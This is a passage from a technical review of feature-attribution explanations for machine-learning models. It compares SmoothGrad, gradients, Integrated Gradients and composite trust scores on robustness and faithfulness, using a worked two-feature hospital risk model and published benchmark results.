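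*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2025) also finds that stronger smoothing moves SmoothGrad's maps further from the plain gradient but makes them more stable under the randomness of training. A hospital that retrains its model every month may value this stability, but it is different from robustness to changes in a patient's readings.

These positions differ mostly in how large a change an explanation is expected to predict. Tan and Tian, as well as Mehrpanah and colleagues, compare the explanation with the gradient, which describes infinitesimal changes, while Yeh and colleagues used large changes. For tests with Gaussian noise, the formula for infidelity covers both cases. Smoothing helps if it brings the explanation closer to SmoothGrad at the test's noise level, and it cannot help when that level is zero. The positions should all agree when the model is nearly linear over the distance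 tested, because smoothing then changes almost nothing. This also explains why a smoother model eases the conflict between robustness and faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered both the sensitivity and the infidelity of gradient explanations, and Subhash and colleagues also recommend it for improving both properties together.

### Stable explanations of unstable models

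An explanation that changes sharply may still be accurate. For this reason, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would show unstable features to a developer but not to someone studying the underlying phenomenon. An unstable feature could be background noise that an image classifier relies on for only some images.

Potyka and colleagues take the stricter view that explanation scores should be robust only if the model is. If a model behaves discontinuously, they argue, a faithful explanation has to reflect that. Otherwise, it describes what the user expects the model to do instead of what it does.

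They make the demand precise with a property called local qualitative faithfulness. If a feature has a positive score, raising the feature slightly must increase the output and lowering it slightly must decrease the output, with the reverse for a negative score. The size of change allowed can depend on the input. Their example is a detector that flags values far from zero in either direction. Its output is V-shaped, like the risk from temperature, so no single sign can be right over the whole range. For the patient at $(0.1, 0)$, a positive temperature score is correct for changes of less than 0.2 degrees, since the risk at $-0.1$ is again 0.1. At $(0.01, 0)$, it is correct only for changes of less than 0.02 degrees.

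SmoothGrad also passes this test in the two-feature model, because its temperature score always has the right sign. It can fail when a model's output oscillates rapidly. For the risk score $\sin(x) + 0.01\sin(100x)$ from the discussion of averaging, the slope at $x = 0.471$ is −0.11, but SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.05$ gives +0.89. By Potyka and colleagues' standard, SmoothGrad is wrong. However, the risk falls by less than 0.001, over a stretch of about 0.009, before rising again. A developer looking for overfitting needs the −0.11, but it would mislead a doctor deciding whether a higher reading is dangerous.

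The rule that only robust models deserve robust scores also does not specify which kind of robustness the model needs. The two-feature model has robust predictions but not robust slopes. Potyka and colleagues suggest that fragile gradients are mostly a problem with discrete data, such as words, and restrict their theory to differentiable classifiers. But with softplus at $\beta = 100$, the two-feature model is differentiable everywhere, and its temperature score still changes from almost exactly 1 to almost exactly −1 between $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$.

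An unstable model can therefore have a stable explanation if the software states the scale to which the explanation applies. The software can accurately describe a temperature score of 0.08 as the "average slope for changes of about 1 degree", but not as the "effect of temperature for this patient". Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people preferred faithful explanations for auditing a model's compliance and robust ones for reasoning about what would happen if an input changed. However, a stable score supports such reasoning only if it predicts the effect of the changes that the person has in mind.

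### Randomising the model's weights

A simpler way to check whether an explanation depends on the model is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes, as Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The hospital's constant explanation fails this check because it returns $(0, 1)$ for the randomised model too.

Yeh and colleagues applied the check to ResNet-50, randomising only its last layer. They then computed the rank correlation between the explanations of the original and the altered network, where a low value is better:

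| Explanation | With signs | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients with smoothing | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Lowest infidelity when squares are removed | 0.13 | 0.28 |

When the signs were kept, all five explanations changed greatly, and smoothing lowered the correlation slightly. When absolute values were used, the first four still had a correlation of about 0.6 after the network could no longer classify. Smoothing made no clear difference, so these results do not suggest that it makes an explanation less dependent on the model.

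The high correlations do not prove that the explanations are unfaithful either. If we reverse the sign of every output weight in the two-feature model, a fever now lowers the risk. The gradient explanation correctly changes from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(-1, -0.5)$, but its absolute values stay the same. In ResNet-50, the earlier layers still respond to the same edges and textures after the last layer changes, so the output may well remain sensitive to many of the same pixels. Randomising more layers would test absolute values more fairly. Shared zeros can also inflate these correlations, as they do for images of digits.

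Passing the check is also weak evidence of faithfulness. If an explainer draws its scores at random, the scores before and after any change to the model have a correlation near zero, so it passes. The check can detect explanations that ignore the model, but it does not show whether the others describe the model correctly.

### Removing features and retraining

Another common test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's accuracy or confidence falls. The deletions make the image unlike anything in the training data, which may itself cause the fall, rather than the loss of important features. To address this, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. ROAR deletes the top-ranked features from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the explanation found the important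 features, the new model should do badly. Many popular explanation methods did no better than deleting pixels at random.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced this result and traced much of it to the signs of the feature scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so features with strongly negative scores remain, and these often carry information about the correct class. In one image of a kite, pixels on the kite had negative scores, so it was still recognisable after 90% of the pixels had been removed.

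Redundant features cause a similar error. Suppose two blood tests carry the same information and the hospital's model uses only the first. A faithful explanation names that test, but after ROAR deletes it, the retrained model uses the other one and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation looks useless.

Cai and colleagues reverse the procedure and keep the top-ranked features instead. They also retrain only the last layer of the original network, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, which is about 100 times as fast as full retraining. With the earlier layers fixed, the network cannot easily switch to a feature that it previously ignored. Their score combines this test with one that removes the features with the largest absolute scores. It is the area between the two accuracy curves as the share of deleted features rises from 10% to 90%, and a random explanation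 should score about zero:

| Network and data | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 | – |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 | – |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 | – |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

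SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient on all five networks, and smoothing improved Integrated Gradients on both networks where Cai and colleagues tried it. These results support Yeh and colleagues' view of smoothing. They are also expected from the scale argument, because deleting a large share of an image's pixels is a very large change. They do not show how well either method describes the effect of a small change.

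The evidence for the new test is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the gradient, and they treat this order as a sign that the test works. Deletion also suits Integrated Gradients, which measures each feature against a baseline that stands for its absence. The test doesn't rule out constant explanations either. The subject of a photograph is usually near the middle, so an explanation that always highlights the central pixels might do much better than a random one. A study that uses retraining could include such an explanation as a control.

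### Tests with a known answer

Checking an explanation is more direct when the tester knows how the model works. Potyka and colleagues used logistic regression, whose output is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$ up to a constant term in the exponent. Its gradient is $p(1 - p)\,w$, so the weights $w$ give the correct sign and relative size of every feature's effect, for every input. Even on this simple model, LIME and SHAP could both give unfaithful scores, although LIME did well overall.

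Such a model is too simple to settle the dispute about smoothing. SmoothGrad averages $p(1 - p)\,w$ over noisy copies of the input, which always gives a positive multiple of $w$, so the noise can't change the ranking of the features or the sign of any attribution. Smoothing does reverse the ranking in the two-feature model, where the answer is also known. A test of averaged explanations therefore needs a model whose gradient changes direction between inputs.

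For a more realistic test, Yeh and colleagues made images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two classifiers on them. For the first classifier, the picture always matched the caption during training, and it learned to rely on the picture, with 90% accuracy from the picture alone and 50% from the caption alone. For the second, they replaced the picture at random 60% of the time, and it learned to rely on the caption, with 98% accuracy from the caption alone. Sixteen people then saw explanations of each classifier's predictions and had to say which half of the image it was using.

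| Explanation | Infidelity | Users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Lowest-infidelity explanation | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Each accuracy figure is based on 32 answers, two from each person. People gave about 15, 16 and 17 correct answers with the first three explanations, which is what guessing would produce. SmoothGrad lowered infidelity by almost a third but did not measurably help people identify the half that mattered.

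Users gave 28 correct answers out of 32 with the lowest-infidelity explanation, but it had a large advantage. Yeh and colleagues computed it from perturbations that removed exactly one half of the image, so its scores had to show how much the output depended on each of the two regions the users were choosing between. The experiment shows that an explanation can be very helpful when its perturbations match the user's question, but not that low infidelity helps when nobody knows the candidate regions in advance, as is usually the case in a hospital.

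## Reporting robustness and faithfulness together

An audit that measures both properties produces at least two numbers for each explanation method, and it is tempting to merge them into one. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, do this for predictions of malnutrition in Madagascar. In earlier work they had found that SHAP and LIME often explained nearly identical inputs differently, and they wanted a check that officials could apply before acting on an explanation. Their trust score is

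$$T = \alpha R + \beta F, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1,$$

where $R$ stands for robustness and $F$ for fidelity, their word for faithfulness. The default weights are equal.

To compute $R$, the auditor adds noise to the input, rescales the feature scores to sum to 1, and subtracts the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new scores from 1. This divergence is zero when the two sets of scores are identical. To compute $F$, the auditor replaces the $k$ highest-ranked features with their average values, which turns the input $x$ into $x_k$, and calculates

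$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_k)|}{|f(x)|}.$$

$F$ is the mean of $F_k$ over several values of $k$.

A model can predict accurately and still have uninformative explanations. Ralinirina and colleagues tested three classifiers on 253 records with 83 features. All three had an AUC above 0.99, yet for some records SHAP gave every feature a score of zero when explaining XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees.

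### What a constant explanation earns

An explanation that never changes has $R = 1$, so with equal weights it scores $0.5 + 0.5F$. For XGBoost, $F$ was about 0.62 for both SHAP and LIME, regardless of how many features the auditors removed. A constant explanation with the same fidelity would score 0.81, more than SHAP (0.799) or LIME (0.640). The empty explanations also do well on robustness because the auditors add a tiny constant to every score to avoid dividing by zero, which turns any all-zero explanation into the same list of equal scores.

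The fidelity formula is also faulty because it gives 1 when removing the top features does not change the prediction, whereas Ralinirina and colleagues interpret a value near 1 as a sign that the prediction shifts. They calculated their results with the formula, so LIME got the higher fidelity on the neural network even though removing its top three features changed the output by an average of 1.6%, compared with 16% for SHAP. LIME also got the higher trust score, 0.812 against 0.729. If fidelity were the size of the change instead, the trust scores would be 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP.

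The same correction affects their finding that regularising the models raised every trust score. For SHAP, the corrected score would stay the same on the random forest and fall on the other two models.

In the two-feature model, suppose both readings average zero and the auditor removes the feature each explanation ranks first by replacing it with that average. For the patient at $(0.1, 0)$, the hospital's constant explanation $(0, 1)$ ranks the second reading first. That reading is already zero, so removing it changes nothing, and the constant explanation's trust score is 1. The gradient explanation ranks temperature first, and removing temperature takes the risk from 0.1 to 0, so its fidelity is 0. The divergence requires non-negative scores, so the auditor uses the gradient's absolute values, which are the same on both sides of the kink. The gradient explanation's robustness is therefore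 1, and its trust score is 0.5.

Correcting the direction of the formula swaps the two results and puts them in the right order. However, the constant explanation still scores 0.5 even though it ignores temperature, and the gradient's perfect score doesn't show that its sign reverses completely. Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses nuance and suggest adjusting the weights to the setting, but whatever the weights, readers can't tell from the score which of the two properties produced it.

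### Choosing the trade-off openly

A weighted sum does less harm when a developer uses it to construct an explanation and then reports each property separately. The method of Tadesse and colleagues works this way. The earlier example with two patients used only faithfulness and robustness, but Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, also include smoothness and complexity. With $w_n$ for the attribution of input $x_n$ and $w_{n,i}$ for its score for feature $i$, the method minimises

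$$\lambda_F \sum_n \|w_n - \nabla f(x_n)\|^2 + \lambda_R \sum_{n,m} S_{nm}\|w_n - w_m\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_n \sum_{i,j} \tilde S_{ij}(w_{n,i} - w_{n,j})^2 + \lambda_C \sum_n \|w_n\|_1.$$

$S_{nm}$ measures how similar two inputs are, and $\tilde S_{ij}$ measures how similar two features are. The smoothness term gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, but similar scores make little sense for unrelated features such as temperature and a blood test. The complexity term sums the absolute scores, which pushes small scores to zero.

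For the patients at $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$, raising the robustness weight from 0 to 0.5 (with $\lambda_F = 1$) lowers the squared difference between their explanations from 4 to 1 and raises the squared distance from the gradients from 0 to 0.5. Removing the remaining difference would take a very large weight and raise that squared distance to 2. Both patients would then get $(0, 0.5)$, the average of their gradients. A constant explanation is therefore one end of the range, and reporting both measures shows how much faithfulness it loses.

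Penalising complexity can also make an explanation less faithful. If $\lambda_F = \lambda_C = 1$ and the other weights are zero, the explanation for the patient at $(0.1, 0)$ changes from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(0.5, 0)$, which omits a reading that affects the risk.

A rival method uses a genetic algorithm to produce a random collection of good compromises. On one oscillating function, it covered the combinations of faithfulness and robustness well but, when complexity was added, missed many of the simple explanations. Direct optimisation found those as well. Direct optimisation took under a hundredth of a second on small problems, compared with about 40 seconds for the genetic algorithm, but Tadesse and colleagues say it does not yet scale well to large inputs such as images.

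The robustness term makes each explanation depend on the others, so the basic method needs all the inputs in advance. Tadesse and colleagues handle inputs that arrive one at a time by using Gaussian process regression to fit a smooth function to the gradients at a stored set of inputs. As they stored more inputs, the results quickly approached those of optimising all the explanations together.

A developer should publish the resulting faithfulness and robustness losses alongside the weights, because the weights' effect depends on the units of the features and on how many pairs of inputs count as similar. For example, $\lambda_R = 0.5$ can produce heavy smoothing on one dataset and almost none on another.

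### How often metrics agree

Each property also has many competing metrics. The benchmark by Klein and colleagues, in which rankings by local Lipschitz estimate and by relative stability were very different, also included 11 faithfulness metrics and 3 complexity metrics. It covered 7,560 combinations of explanation method, metric, dataset and model, with 50 scores for each.

Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics for one property ranked a method more consistently than random rankings would. For Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP on images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. For occlusion, DeepLIFT, ScoreCAM and gradient times input, they agreed in only about 27% of cases. Chance alone would give agreement in about 10% of cases at the significance level used.

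Some of the disagreement arises because some metrics resemble the methods they are used to evaluate. Occlusion ranked 3rd of 17 methods on a faithfulness metric that, like occlusion, perturbs patches of the image, but 16th on one that changes the image in much finer steps. LRP attention, which combines a transformer's attention weights with relevance propagation, ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Its mean rank of 7.5 suggests a slightly above-average method, but most of the metrics did not rank it near there.

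Klein and colleagues recommend running many metrics and reporting the mean rank together with its spread. The spread helps readers notice cases like LRP attention, but several of the metrics work in nearly the same way, so a mean rank counts some ideas two or three times. Klein and colleagues also used small search budgets, with five neighbours per image for the local Lipschitz estimate and ten for max-sensitivity.

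The study left out synthetic baselines because its purpose was to compare methods with one another, so a method could rank first of 17 without beating a constant explanation. In a side experiment, SmoothGrad did not substantially improve either robustness or faithfulness, contrary to much of the earlier evidence. Sampling noise may partly explain this result.

### Why faithfulness criteria disagree

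Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement comes from three choices that "describes the model accurately" leaves open, rather than from measurement error. The choices are what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs test that claim, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight criteria in these terms. Infidelity, for example, treats the scores as predictions of how far the output will change. Comprehensiveness treats the top features as necessary and measures how far the output falls without them. Sufficiency treats them as enough on their own and measures how far the output falls when only they remain.

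They use a model with four features, each present or absent, to prove that a different explanation can score best on each of these three criteria. The model outputs 20 when all four features are present. Removing one lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two highest-scoring features count as the explanation.

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
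|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1, while features 2 and 3 produce 7. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output most, because it leaves only features 1 and 2. Each of the three attributions is best on at least one criterion, and averaging the three criteria would hide which.

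The intended use can settle some of these choices. Shanklin and colleagues describe a loan applicant whose short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each feature, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries. But if the credit-use figure is wrong, correcting it alone would lower the log-odds by 4, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. A lender can defend the Shapley ranking as a way to divide responsibility for the refusal, but it is harder to defend if the notice is meant to help applicants find errors.

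When metrics disagree, Klein and colleagues add more metrics, while Shanklin and colleagues justify a choice among them. A benchmark needs a broad set of metrics if its users are unknown. A hospital knows which decision its explanations support, so it should choose a test that fits that decision in advance and explain the choice.

### Separate columns

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, report faithfulness, robustness and dependence on the model's weights side by side. Their faithfulness score measures how quickly the model's confidence rises as the top-ranked pixels appear, minus the same measure as they disappear. Robustness is average sensitivity. The last column is the rank correlation from the weight-randomisation check, where a value near zero is best. These are some of their results, averaged over several image classifiers:

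| Method | Faithfulness (high is better) | Average sensitivity (low is better) | Correlation after randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM (their method) | 0.494 | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 0.362 | −0.017 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 1.298 | 0.016 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.294 | 1.332 | 0.075 |

A constant explanation would have a sensitivity of 0 but a correlation of 1, so readers would spot it in the table at once.

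Ra-NEM's lead in the faithfulness column should be discounted somewhat, because Møller and colleagues trained it to maximise that kind of score. The size of the lead also depends on how the test hides pixels. On one network, Ra-NEM beat RISE by 0.199 when the test replaced them with zeros and by 0.063 when it blurred them, though the methods ranked in the same order.

### What a report should state

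Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and the output explained, how the scores are processed before display, the baseline, the perturbations, the number of samples and the random seeds. It also includes a randomisation check, at least one metric of faithfulness or stability from each group, and the known ways the method can fail.

The checklist does not require scores for constant or random explanations, and its examples show why these matter. One example reports an infidelity of 0.012 for a credit risk model. If the test noise typically changes that model's output by 0.11, an explanation of all zeros also scores 0.012. The other example reports a max-sensitivity of 0.18 and a radius of 0.02 but omits the distance and the search method used.

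The table below keeps the items that most affect robustness and faithfulness results and adds the missing ones. Its right-hand column gives the entries for SmoothGrad on the two-feature model.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, output and inputs tested | Risk score of the hospital's ReLU model, for one patient at (0.1, 0) |
| Whether smoothing changed the model or only the explanation | Only the explanation; the predictions come from the original model |
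| Noise level and number of samples | Gaussian, σ = 0.2 for each reading, no clipping; 5,000 samples, giving the temperature score a standard error of 0.013 |
| Radius and shape of the neighbourhood | Temperature within 0.2 degrees, the assumed thermometer error; second reading fixed |
| Distance between explanations | Euclidean, with signs kept |
| Normalisation | Results both unscaled and with every attribution scaled to length 1 |
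| Search method and budget | Exact calculation for unlimited samples; a network would need a search, with the number of explanations per input |
| Perturbations for faithfulness | Steps of ±0.05, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, on both readings |
| Baselines | Two constants, and a random direction drawn afresh for each input, with the same length as the SmoothGrad attribution |

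A real report would cover many patients. For this one, the results are:

| Explanation | Max-sensitivity | Max-sensitivity, scaled | Infidelity, steps of ±0.05 | Infidelity, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: (0.38, 0.5) | 0.77 | 1.22 | 0.0010 | 0.018 |
| Gradient: (1, 0.5) | 2 | 1.79 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Always (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.024 |
| Always (0, 0) | 0 | undefined | 0.0031 | 0.034 |
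| Random direction | 1.26 | 2 | 0.0041 | 0.050 |

For changes of about 0.2 degrees, SmoothGrad accounts for 46% of the mean squared change in risk. The constant $(0, 0.5)$ accounts for 29%, so the temperature score contributes the other 17 percentage points. The scaled column shows that SmoothGrad can still change a lot for temperature differences within the thermometer's error.

Merging these results into a single score would lose what the separate measures show, even if higher is better on both. Suppose the hospital defines robustness as 1 minus half the scaled max-sensitivity, and faithfulness as the share of the change in risk that the explanation accounts for under Gaussian noise. With equal weights, SmoothGrad scores 0.43 and the constant $(0, 0.5)$ scores 0.65. The row of zeros scores 0.50 if the hospital counts it as perfectly robust. SmoothGrad beats the constant $(0, 0.5)$ only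 if robustness has a weight below 22%.
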